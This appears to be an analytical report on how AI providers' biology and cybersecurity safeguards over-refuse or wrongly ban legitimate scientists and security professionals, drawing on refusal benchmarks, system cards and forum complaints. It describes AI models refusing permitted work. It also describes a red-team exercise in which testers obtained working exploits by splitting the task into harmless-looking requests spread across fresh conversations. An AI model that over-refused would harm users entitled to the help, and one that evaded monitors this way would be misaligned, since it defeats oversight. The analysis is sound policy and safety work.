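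A refusal on the routine set is not automatically a mistake. The researchers say that these tasks are not perfectly safe, and that refusing them means applying a stricter standard than scientific journals do when they publish such methods. Half of the 16 authors work for LatchBio, which sells software for analysing biological data, or its partner American Wetware, and such companies gain if AI providers refuse less. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of them, Patrick Boyle, calling his daily experience with frontier AI "one of frustration". The commercial interest could have affected which tasks seemed routine, though it is no reason to doubt the counts. Outsiders can't check the choice of tasks because only two of the 107 are public.

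### Does the wording trigger the refusals?

Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that both kinds of refusal have a single trigger, the surface text of the request. Routine tasks are full of words like "pathogen", and even the red-team tasks contain phrases such as "protein expression" that a filter might detect.

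The correlation can't establish this, because models that differ only in general strictness would produce it too. For example, three models that refuse 10%, 20% and 30% of routine tasks and 30%, 60% and 90% of hidden hazards would show a perfect correlation, although each recognises hazards well enough to refuse them three times as often as routine tasks. The 16 configurations also aren't independent. They come from ten models and four providers, and half are Anthropic's, so the correlation largely reflects some companies being stricter than others.

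It is more telling that routine tasks were refused more often than hazardous ones, because a system that examined the attached files should show the opposite pattern. But this doesn't show whether wording or topic triggered the refusals. A filter that interpreted every sentence correctly but was instructed to block work on toxins would also stop the antivenom task and miss the toxin in the file. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to rewrite the same tasks without the alarming words, or add those words to harmless tasks, and the benchmark includes no such comparison.

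*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by comparing prompts within each model. It contains 141 protein-design prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set share a task but have different targets. The benign version concerns a human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from an organism under the tightest controls. In May 2026 the team sent every prompt five times to 19 models.

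Three of the four Claude models refused about a third of the benign prompts, 92% of the borderline ones and all of the dual-use ones. The task was the same in every prompt, so something about the target caused the difference in refusals. The trigger could still have been a word used to describe the target, because the published example of a dual-use prompt calls its target a toxin and a "select agent", the US term for the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins.

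The borderline prompts provide a better test. Across all four Claude models, Anthropic's safeguards refused every borderline prompt in seven of the eight kinds of task. In the eighth, which asked for computer scripts to handle data on the same class of pathogens, they refused only 35%. A filter that only looked for pathogen names would have refused the rest as well. Refusals also varied by task for harmless human proteins, from 10% for predicting a protein's structure to 100% for improving its stability, though the stability task had only three benign prompts.

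Anthropic's refusals seem to depend on the combination of organism and task, which is closer to what people mean by topic. A plain list of forbidden words does not explain them. The weaker claim, that the filters respond to the request and not to the biology in the attached data, still holds. A toxicologist could learn to avoid forbidden words, but if the topic triggers the refusal, they need the provider to change its policy or accept proof of who they are.

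OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fits neither account. It refused a larger share of benign prompts (58%) than of borderline ones (52%), and it refused 97% of the scripting tasks that Anthropic's safeguards restricted least.

### What each benchmark counts as a correct refusal

Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting its refusal rate on benign prompts from its refusal rate on dual-use prompts. This difference, called Youden's J, equals 1 when a model refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones. The score therefore treats refusing dual-use work as correct, even though those prompts have a legitimate research purpose. It excludes the team's 15 prompts that openly request harmful optimisation with no protective purpose, which any well-designed model should refuse.

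| Model | Openly harmful prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 82% | 3% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 33% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 88% | 58% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 17% | 4% | 0.13 |

Gemini has the worst score in the table, but it would be the most useful of the five for a toxicologist with an honest purpose, because it refused nearly all of the openly harmful prompts and few of the others. It may also be too permissive, depending on whether a stranger who gives a respectable reason should get help with a toxin. We can't judge that from the openly harmful prompts, because they are easy to recognise.

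Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so when Opus 4.7 refused 23 more prompts, 21 of them benign, the benchmark showed only a disadvantage to legitimate users. Low refusal rates can also be a bad sign. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 almost never refused benign prompts, but each refused only one of 75 attempts at the openly harmful ones.

Like LatchBio's team, RefusalBench's researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had run into inconsistent refusals in their own work. They have published the main set of prompts, so others can at least check whether those labelled benign are harmless.

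SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, favors stronger safeguards. Its benchmark, BioTIER, has 542 prompts written by 15 PhD-level experts. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, models should refuse 249 of them no matter who asks, because they concern catastrophic weapons, and should always answer another 144 on harmless biology. Models should refuse the remaining 149, which cover dual-use research, for the general public but answer them for verified researchers.

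SecureBio tested 52 models on BioTIER and concluded that only a minority have a problem with over-refusal. Almost all of them answered almost every harmless question, many scored 100%, and the lowest score was 75%. In RefusalBench, by contrast, a Claude model refused 77% of benign prompts, but the two benchmarks test different things. BioTIER's harmless set contains questions about biology, including some that border on danger, whereas RefusalBench contains requests for help with protein engineering. BioTIER's models also go back to 2022, and many of the older and smaller ones rarely refused any kind of question. Most importantly, if a model refused a legitimate virologist's dual-use question, BioTIER would count the refusal as a success, unless the model was serving verified researchers.

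BioTIER's own results suggest that wrong refusals are partly avoidable. Most of the wrongly refused questions were at the edge of dangerous topics, not in basic biology, and the accompanying paper, *BioTIER* (2026), calls for a better definition of that edge. After Google tightened its safeguards during the research, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more of the dangerous prompts, with no loss on the harmless ones.

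### Professions without measurements

None of these benchmarks uses questions that toxicologists, clinicians, students or public-health staff asked in their work. The cobra-toxin task and RefusalBench's toxin proteins are broadly part of toxicology, but they concern protein design rather than a patient who has swallowed something. BioTIER does not yet cover chemical hazards, so it probably misses most of what a poison centre deals with, including painkillers, pesticides and plants such as oleander.

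The main evidence about clinicians is Anthropic's statement that they will now get more support from Fable 5, but Anthropic published no separate figure for them. The evidence about students is the anonymous complaint about coursework, which Anthropic indirectly confirmed. There appears to be no published measurement for poison-centre staff or public-health agencies. A poison centre could obtain one without much difficulty by removing the personal details from a few hundred past enquiries, submitting them to several models and counting the refusals.

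The benchmarks also measure only refused requests. The researchers sent prompts and recorded the answers, and Anthropic's 85% counts fallbacks. No one has reported how often biologists' accounts are flagged or banned, though the Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* shows that Anthropic has also acted against individual scientists.

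### The biologists' objections

The anonymous biologist objects mainly that outsiders cannot examine the tests behind the restrictions. Fable 5's system card names several biological evaluations without publishing their inputs, outputs or how Anthropic graded them. The complaint is fair because these tests are the justification for blocking a whole field. But publishing them could help attackers, and LatchBio's team withheld nearly all of its tasks for a similar reason. SecureBio compromises by giving BioTIER to developers and verified biosecurity researchers on request.

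The post lists apparent errors in BioMysteryBench, an Anthropic benchmark that outsiders can inspect, as evidence of carelessness. One question is which human organ a dataset came from, although the genes are clearly from a mouse. This evidence is weaker because BioMysteryBench tests data analysis, not risk, and because the author, who claims no professional expertise in the field, checked it briefly and allows that some of the criticisms may be wrong. The post's sponsor, Mechanize, sells training environments to AI companies, and the post quotes Mechanize's essays at length to support its argument.

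They disagree more deeply about what prevents people from making biological weapons. The biologist argues that slow experiments limit biology far more than a shortage of intelligence does, so dangerous abilities will arrive gradually and governments will have time to respond. Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable 5 could give an attacker significant help unavailable elsewhere. Wintermute and colleagues accept that the danger is real but, like OpenAI, expect misuse to take many exchanges with a model. These would alternate with laboratory work, and DNA suppliers and biosafety committees provide further checks. If the researchers are right, a provider has less reason to block every question that might come from an attacker.

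The biologist also claims that restrictions in the United States would delay access to these abilities by less than a year, because Chinese companies release comparable models. SecureBio similarly reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones by about four months, and that the best of those it tested refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. The biologist sees this as a reason to loosen restrictions on closed models, while SecureBio wants better safeguards across the industry, including on open models.

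## Security researchers and software developers

Computer security has the same problem as toxicology, but it affects more people, because everyone who writes software has to find and fix flaws in it. A defender may also write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, to learn how urgently the flaw needs fixing. Someone investigating a break-in takes apart the intruder's malware (malicious software) to see what it did. Attackers also look for flaws, write exploits and study other people's malware.

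The difference is permission. A penetration tester has a contract that names the systems to attack, but the model can't check it.

Anthropic tries to avoid this problem in its rules for Claude Fable 5 by sorting security tasks, rather than people, into four tiers. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should also block high-risk dual-use tasks, such as penetration testing and developing exploits. Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk dual-use tasks, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but still blocks "a large fraction" of them as a safety margin. Benign tasks include debugging, patching, reading logs and responding to a break-in, and Anthropic considers any block on them a likely false positive.

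A single job can fall into several tiers. Anthropic treats reverse engineering malware (working out how it functions) as benign but prohibits debugging it, even though an analyst may have to repair a damaged sample before it will run. Anthropic also prohibits techniques for evading antivirus software, although it says that defenders use them regularly. The benign label doesn't fully protect analysts either, because as of autumn 2026 Anthropic still warned on a help page that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on the generally available models.

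### What 832 banned accounts asked for

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Analysts matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' techniques. The table compares some of the results with a hypothetical but ordinary week of penetration testing.

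| Task | Banned accounts | A penetration tester's week |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing an attack, for example by writing malware | 560 of 832 (67.3%) | Monday: writes a harmless program that imitates malware, to see whether the client's antivirus software notices |
| Phishing (deceptive messages that help an attacker get in) | Use of AI fell by 8.6% over the period | Tuesday: emails the client's staff a fake invoice and counts who opens it |
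| Account discovery (finding the valid accounts on a network) | Use of AI rose by 8.9% over the period | Wednesday: lists the accounts on the client's network and looks for forgotten ones |
| Lateral movement (going deeper into a compromised network) | 54 of 832 (6.5%) | Thursday: tries to get from a receptionist's laptop to the payroll server |

On Friday the tester asks for help writing a report on what the client should repair, which is probably the only request of the week that would not be useful to an attacker.

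The percentages describe what attackers ask for, not how likely someone who makes the same request is to be an attacker. That likelihood also depends on how many legitimate users make similar requests, which Anthropic doesn't report. The 832 accounts are only the banned accounts that had enough detail for a thorough assessment. If any of them belonged to testers banned by mistake, the analysis counted their work as attackers' work.

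Anthropic says these findings helped shape its safeguards, including the blocks on malware development. They also suggest that attackers' requests are becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary technical work. Over the year, attackers' use of AI shifted from getting into networks toward working inside them. System administrators also work inside networks, and they list accounts when they check who still has access.

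Counting techniques doesn't help much either. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Anthropic found a more durable sign in the software that high-risk attackers build around the model so that it can carry out successive stages of an attack with little human input. A monitor that looked for this software might avoid flagging testers who work by hand. It would be less help to companies that sell automated penetration tests, since they build much the same software.

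### The rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. As a precaution, OpenAI's monitors could reroute users to GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledged that penetration testing, vulnerability research, large-scale scanning, malware analysis and threat intelligence are important defensive work, but warned that the monitors might reroute people doing such work, as well as developers whose activity merely resembled it. Users could regain access to the newer model by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's verified-access programme for security work.

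Some of them may not have known they had lost it, because at first only an early test version of the Codex command-line tool showed a notice when OpenAI rerouted a request. The company promised to add notices to its other Codex products within days.

*Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News post, describes how Codex suddenly became much slower and felt different to one subscriber on 12 February. The subscriber turned on detailed logs and saw that GPT-5.2 was answering, and later wrote that the problem had come back even after verification with OpenAI. The log shows which model answered but not why, so the cyber monitor is a plausible but unproven cause. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user accused the company of taking away access through "false triggers about cybersecurity".

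A software bug may have caused some of these mistaken flags. In a Hacker News discussion started by usefulposter, a user called connorshinn wrote that a bug at OpenAI had wrongly flagged some users for cyber abuse and that the company appeared to have fixed it. The claim is second-hand, and OpenAI's own description of the safeguards doesn't mention a bug.

If a bug caused most of the wrong flags, the episode is weak evidence of how often the monitors normally make mistakes. But if the monitors were working as designed, the same people could expect to be wrongly flagged again. OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but it didn't give a number.

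### How one message can block the next

In April 2026, vulnerability researchers began getting errors from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The technology site PiunikaWeb reported that tasks which had worked days earlier now failed with a message about "violative cyber content". Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit-development sessions and got the same error every time. PiunikaWeb added that even a simple follow-up could fail if Claude had flagged something earlier in the conversation, and that researchers then had to start over.

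Becker argued that the blocks mostly affect defenders, because real attackers run models on their own machines and no sophisticated attacker would reveal an unknown flaw to Anthropic. That may be true of attackers who have such a flaw to keep secret. But months earlier, Anthropic had disrupted a state-sponsored espionage operation that used Claude Code, and the 832 accounts it banned show that many other attackers use commercial models.

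The blocks also stopped less obviously dangerous work. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) asked Claude Code to find interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks. These are scripts that the version-control program git runs automatically at certain moments, such as when a programmer saves a change. Claude Code refused. The error message suggested editing the last message, starting a new session or, if the refusals continued, switching to an older model.

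A new session can help because a monitor that checks all of a language model's input will recheck the earlier messages in a conversation each time the user writes something. The model doesn't retain those messages, so the software around it supplies them again every time.

Suppose a researcher sends ten messages. The third asks for an exploit and scores 0.9, while the other nine score 0.1 each. The monitor blocks messages that score 0.8 or higher, and the researcher continues the same conversation after a block.

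| What the monitor compares with the threshold | Messages blocked |
|---|---|
| The score of the latest message | 1 (the third) |
| The highest score so far | 8 (the third to the tenth) |
| The average score so far | 0 |

With the second method, the researcher can't even get help with indentation in the eighth message. Averaging would avoid this, but it would also let the exploit request through, so a provider worried about attacks has a reason to prefer something closer to the highest score. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic doesn't explain how its classifiers weigh older messages. But its help page for the Fable models says that editing the previous message before retrying often helps, as one would expect if the old message were the problem.

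Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the check in more detail. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second model. The two verdicts together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic weighted the training data toward long tasks carried out by agents because it considers them the main route to widespread abuse. Long agent sessions are also where an honest researcher's work contains the most earlier material that the classifier could flag.

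Coding agents add to that material themselves, because the model reads every file that Claude Code opens. PiunikaWeb reported that the tool had failed when the developer Theo asked it to analyse its own source code, and that at least one other user had seen agents fail when they came across security-related content in a codebase. A programmer who wants to change the colour of a login button could get a refusal because the agent opened a test file that a colleague wrote to simulate password attacks.

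Providers have good reason to look beyond the latest message, because attackers can split a task into steps that look harmless. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for known flaws. It reported 11 possible successes, one of which was permitted patching. In the other ten, the testers had divided the work into requests that were individually defensive or educational, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, each with help from a weaker model. When testers stated their aim, the safeguards blocked them.

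In one of the four, the testers spread the components over fresh conversations. A monitor that reads only the current conversation can't connect them, so starting again helps an attacker at least as much as it helps a defender. It may also inconvenience the defender more, because someone who has spent an afternoon explaining a complicated program to Claude Code has to explain it again, while an attacker who planned to split the task doesn't need the shared history.

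### Users who do not work as security researchers

Several people whose main job isn't security research have complained on OpenAI's developer forum about flags for "cyber abuse". Their complaints are unverified, and someone OpenAI banned for good reason could write the same thing.

In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter posting as tanwe reported that OpenAI had closed their ChatGPT account and rejected their appeal. The recruiter had been pasting in candidates' résumés to screen them for jobs in offensive security. The résumés included the terms "penetration testing", "exploit development" and "attack automation" because the candidates had done this work for clients. An OpenAI representative moved the case to a private support ticket, so the thread doesn't show whether a false positive caused the closure, as the recruiter suspected.

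The explanation is plausible. A résumé that describes ten years of penetration testing covers much the same subject matter as a request for help with a penetration test, and a recruiter may paste in dozens of résumés a day. Anthropic's classifiers also over-flagged résumés, though probably because of the personal details in them.

A web developer's account was flagged but not banned. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, the developer, horiyuko157, reported using Codex for ordinary HTML and CSS, the languages for the content and appearance of web pages. The only unusual project was a web page editor built from scratch. The warning email didn't say what had triggered it. A reply signed Mark G. suggested that the editor might be responsible because some development workflows can resemble misuse, but that only a manual review could confirm this.

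In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a development team says that OpenAI closed its account on 21 June 2026 and rejected its appeal. The team says it had used Codex to scan its own app for vulnerabilities, as security guides tell developers to do. But OpenAI couldn't have determined who owned the app from the requests alone, and an intruder would also have reason to claim to own the target.

Proof of identity may not prevent a ban either. One user in the thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* reported being banned despite having what the user called "the Cyber certification".

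We can't estimate how common the problem is from forum posts like these, because we don't know how many wrongly flagged users never post, or how many of the people who do post broke the rules. In most of these cases, OpenAI could confirm or refute the user's story by checking the requests themselves and some proof of employment or ownership.

### Fewer interventions with Fable 5.1

Fable 5's cyber safeguards caught even plainly defensive work when Anthropic launched the model in June 2026. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that in his first tests Fable 5 had handed routine incident response, detection and basic forensic tasks over to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Fable 5 as blocking dual-use cyber work, but Anthropic's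 own tiers class incident response as benign. Lee's tests were informal and he gave no counts, but they suggest that the safeguards extended well into defensive work.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with looser safeguards. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic as telling Claude Code users to expect "an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session" than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) says "some users" could see this reduction in interventions. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives rather than interventions.

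A 60% drop in total interventions doesn't necessarily mean a 60% drop in wrong ones. Suppose Fable 5 intervened 100 times, 70 times wrongly and 30 times correctly, and Fable 5.1 intervenes 40 times in the same sessions. If it still makes all 30 correct interventions, wrong ones have fallen from 70 to 10, or by 86%. If Anthropic instead made the classifier more lenient with everyone, wrong interventions might have fallen from 70 to 28 and correct ones from 30 to 12. Both wrong interventions and blocks on attackers would then be down by 60%.

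Part of the drop may also come from a change in the rules. Fable 5 was supposed to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. If it stopped a researcher from looking for one, Anthropic would not have called that a false positive. Fable 5.1 allows everyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code. This change reduces interventions and helps researchers, even if the classifier is no more accurate.

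Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Anthropic reasons that attackers often lack the source code while defenders usually have it. This reasoning makes sense for a company checking its own software, but less sense for a researcher who examines other companies' products, such as hospital infusion pumps, and has only the compiled version.

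Anthropic also tested the safeguards on defensive coding. It sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. This is better evidence than the 60% figure that the newer safeguards make fewer mistakes, because it counts only harmless work. However, it leaves out anyone whose session mixed defence with simulated attacks, as most penetration tests do.

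Anthropic says the Fable models, including the newer 5.2, can help with routine cybersecurity tasks, "but users should expect high fallback rates". Blocked requests about offensive techniques go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, Fable 5.1's classifiers fired so consistently that the company considers the model's performance on such tasks nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

Opus 4.8 has its own filters. In the forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security apps wrote that the model had become almost unusable through the code editor Cursor because most prompts ended in a refusal. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program reduces such blocks for approved professionals, but the developer found no way to apply through Cursor. This account is also unverified.

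Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how often its monitors flag security professionals. OpenAI says only that it expects the checks to affect a small portion of traffic from developers who build on its models. They could still affect a large portion of a penetration tester's traffic, as the tenfold gaps in Google DeepMind's and Reflection AI's tests suggest. Those tests did not cover the monitors used on ChatGPT or Claude.

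The average intervention rate can fall without any improvement for security professionals. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 Claude Code sessions with 100 interventions, 40 might occur in the 50 sessions run by security professionals and 60 in the other 950. Anthropic could cut total interventions by 60% by eliminating those 60, and the professionals would still face all 40 of theirs.

Anthropic could probably estimate how often its classifiers block professionals. Applicants to its Cyber Verification Program state their occupations, so Anthropic could count how often the classifiers blocked them in the weeks before they applied. The estimate would be somewhat too high, because people who are never blocked have little reason to apply.

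## Scientists whose purpose the provider cannot establish

The purpose of a scientist's research may remain unclear even when their employer, qualifications and research plan are all genuine, so proof of employment does not settle every case.

In September 2026, Anthropic described five such cases in the biology part of *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. Anthropic knew of no private company that had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its products to develop biological weapons. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic says it does not assert that they intended harm. It banned the accounts even though, according to NBC News (quoted by Common Dreams), it found no concrete instance of a scientist pursuing a nefarious purpose.

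### The five cases

Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions. It says the users got around controls meant to keep out people in regions where it does not offer Claude, which include China, Russia and Iran.

| Research | What raised suspicion | Stated ground for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | The content, a military research institute, and access through an intermediary that hid the users' location | No specific policy named |
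| Adapting bird flu to mammals | The content, a hidden location and an anonymous email address | No specific policy named |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, escape the immune system | A laboratory with state ties, and a reseller's account with links to accounts already banned | No specific policy named |
| Cataloguing and redesigning animal venoms, with the aim of finding new medicines | Paralysing as well as painkilling targets, state support, and outside concern about such research in that country | Evading the regional restrictions |
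| Redesigning toxins by computer | A national research programme, and progress reports that deliberately kept the agents' identities vague | Breaking the regional policy |

In these cases, Anthropic banned accounts whether or not its safeguards had blocked the work. Its classifier blocked every exchange connected with the original chikungunya request, and staff then investigated and banned the accounts. In the bird flu case, the safeguards on the stronger models confined the researcher to weak ones, which gave mostly clerical help. But the classifier did not block the orthopoxvirus work and barely interfered with the venom and toxin projects, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons. The scientists on those projects had received most of the help they asked for by the time they were banned.

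Anthropic can ban someone under its regional policy without establishing their purpose. Its *Commercial terms* make that policy part of the contract, so using Claude from an unsupported region is enough. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that authoritarian governments can compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. This reasoning could apply even to an honest virologist, because their government might later take an interest in the results.

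The ban could therefore be correct under the contract even if the suspicion of misuse was wrong. It could also affect people whom nobody suspected of anything dangerous. The orthopoxvirus account belonged to a reseller, so closing it would have cut off more than a dozen unrelated customers.

### Why a benign appearance clears nobody

Anthropic argues that people who openly say they want to cause harm are usually unsophisticated attackers, because more capable attackers present their work as ordinary science. If so, the fact that a user's work looks like ordinary science is weak evidence that the user is a legitimate scientist.

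A likelihood ratio expresses how much a piece of evidence should change a suspicion:

likelihood ratio = (share of harmful users who show the sign) / (share of legitimate users who show it)

The new odds that a user is harmful are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 10 makes the odds ten times as high, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose that one in 1,000 scientists working on dangerous viruses has a harmful purpose, and that 90% of the harmful scientists and 95% of the others look benign in their conversations with Claude. If a scientist looks benign, the chance that they are harmful falls only from 0.1% to 0.095%. An investigator who reads thousands of a scientist's messages and finds nothing sinister therefore learns almost nothing about whether that scientist is harmful.

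The same ratio also shows that a benign appearance is no reason for suspicion, even though some attackers maintain what Anthropic calls "plausible deniability". If 95% of legitimate scientists look benign, the ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, even if every attacker looks benign too.

Anthropic's argument, however, covers only sophisticated attackers. If half of all harmful users revealed their intent in their conversations, appearing benign would roughly halve the odds that a user was harmful. The value of reading the conversations therefore depends on how many attackers are careless, and nobody has measured that among virologists.

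Several details in the five cases are similarly ambiguous. The orthopoxvirus application focused on weakening a virus, which is reassuring, but Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would help someone preserve or strengthen it. Later documents from the chikungunya project emphasised loss of function in the virus rather than gain. That may describe the work accurately, or the team may have chosen safer-sounding words. Anthropic also says the venom researchers showed awareness of the dual-use problem because they cited articles about it, but a conscientious scientist would cite those articles too.

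Even scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A flag on one of them would have been wrong about the person, because only the programme had a harmful purpose. Stopping the work could still have been right.

### What hiding one's location proves

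In an unsupported region, a disguised location and an account under an invented name are weak evidence of misuse, even though they look suspicious. Scientists there have to hide where they are to use Claude at all, or pay someone else to do it. Nearly every user there shows signs of concealment, whether their purpose is a weapon or a vaccine, so the likelihood ratio is again close to 1.

Such workarounds are common among scientists. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's typical wording in the abstracts of scientific preprints. They estimated that by August 2023 about 22% of preprints from China, where ChatGPT was not legally available, showed its use, compared with 11% from countries where it was. Opening an account at the time required an internet address and a phone number in a permitted country. The study infers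 use from wording, and it concerns ChatGPT rather than Claude. Still, if perhaps a fifth of a country's preprints involve such workarounds, using one is weak evidence of weapons work.

Using a reseller is also weak evidence. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers of AI models in the code behind 187 academic papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Most of the authors worked in regions such as China where access is restricted. Zhang and colleagues explicitly decline to treat the use of these services alone as misconduct. The customer may not have arranged the disguise. In the orthopoxvirus case, the reseller ran the account, and the scientist who wanted a grant application was one of its customers.

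Regional restrictions don't explain why a user would conceal the research itself. The toxin researcher asked Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports, which went beyond what was needed to open an account. Weapons work would explain this, but so would unpublished results or a funder's secrecy rules. The platform behind the chikungunya request also tried to keep its customers from getting refusals, and its developers described academic researchers as sensitive to them. The anonymous biologist who complained about Fable 5 was sensitive to refusals too.

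### Institutions and the 30-day sweep

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, about the cases. He said that all the pathogens circulate naturally somewhere and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute does not necessarily imply a weapons programme either, since the US military also studies infectious diseases that could affect its troops. Koblentz thought the concealment might mean that the work was secret, or just that the scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. To judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme, he would look at the scientist's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and any independent evidence that the country has such a programme, little of which a provider sees in a conversation.

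Military affiliation is probably still the most informative of the signs. Suppose that 60% of scientists with a harmful purpose work at military institutes, compared with 5% of legitimate ones. The likelihood ratio is 12, so the chance of a harmful purpose rises from 0.1% to about 1.2%. Nearly 99 of every 100 scientists flagged on this basis would therefore be legitimate.

Anthropic has some evidence on how well a user's institution works as a signal of misuse. It searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Even if every dual-use project were harmful, a monitor that flagged all 35 would be wrong about most of them.

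Gounder points out that Anthropic did not say how many of the efforts were dual-use. McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes all of the roughly 35 efforts as having "potentially concerning activity". The mistake is understandable, because Anthropic uses almost the same phrase just before introducing the sweep, but it casts suspicion on ordinary researchers.

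The sweep also lacks a comparison with American and European universities, where 30 days of activity would presumably also show mostly ordinary biology and some dual-use work. Without knowing the share of dual-use work there, we can't tell whether scientists at the institutions Anthropic searched do more of it than anyone else. Their affiliation and country count against them before anyone has read their requests, as nationality has in some benefit-fraud scoring.

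### Anthropic's case for acting

Anthropic considers these signs together. It argues that interactions that look harmless separately can be clear warnings when investigators see them in context. In the chikungunya case, the combination of the research and a military institute led staff to investigate further.

This is a reasonable way to investigate, provided the signs are independent. Four independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would together raise the odds 81-fold. Suppose the four are an unsupported region, a hidden location, a reseller and a throwaway email address. If people need the last three to use Claude from an unsupported region, those three add nothing to the first, and the combined ratio is still 3. The military institute and the vague progress reports are more useful because they don't follow from the region. Anthropic does not explain how much weight it gave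 each sign.

The stronger argument is that missing a real attacker could have severe consequences. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times story, that Anthropic erred on the side of caution for this reason. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, acknowledges that it doesn't know whether anyone meant to weaponise the research.

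Let p be the chance that a user is harmful, C the cost of banning a legitimate scientist, H the harm a weapons programme would do, and r the share of that harm which a ban prevents. A ban does more good than harm if

p × r × H > (1 − p) × C

If H is 10,000 times C and a ban would prevent all the harm, Anthropic should ban anyone whose chance of being harmful exceeds about 0.01%, even if nearly everyone it banned was harmless. But bans prevent much less than all the harm. The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days, and Anthropic judged that Claude had given the bird flu researcher only limited help. If a ban prevents 1% of the harm, the threshold rises to about 1%. In the invented example, the scientist at the military institute is just above that, at 1.2%, and would be banned, while a civilian virologist, at 0.1%, would keep the account.

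Bans may have benefits that this formula leaves out. The investigations also gave Anthropic information to share with authorities and other AI companies, and helped it improve its safeguards. But Anthropic can share what it learned without banning anyone, and a mistaken report to a government could harm a scientist more than losing an account would.

### How biosecurity experts responded

Experts disagreed mostly about what the cases were evidence of. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, described the users to Volz as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", which Anthropic had not said. He believes that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing biological weapons, and would deny all their researchers access to such capable models. Because this recommendation is based on the researchers' countries, it would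 hold even if all five scientists were innocent.

Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who also reviewed the findings, said they supported concerns about bad actors covertly using AI. David Stiefel, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, praised Anthropic's openness and warned against both dismissing the findings and overreacting. But he also called the findings clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. That goes too far for the biology cases, which clearly show that scientists evaded access restrictions but not what they wanted the access for.

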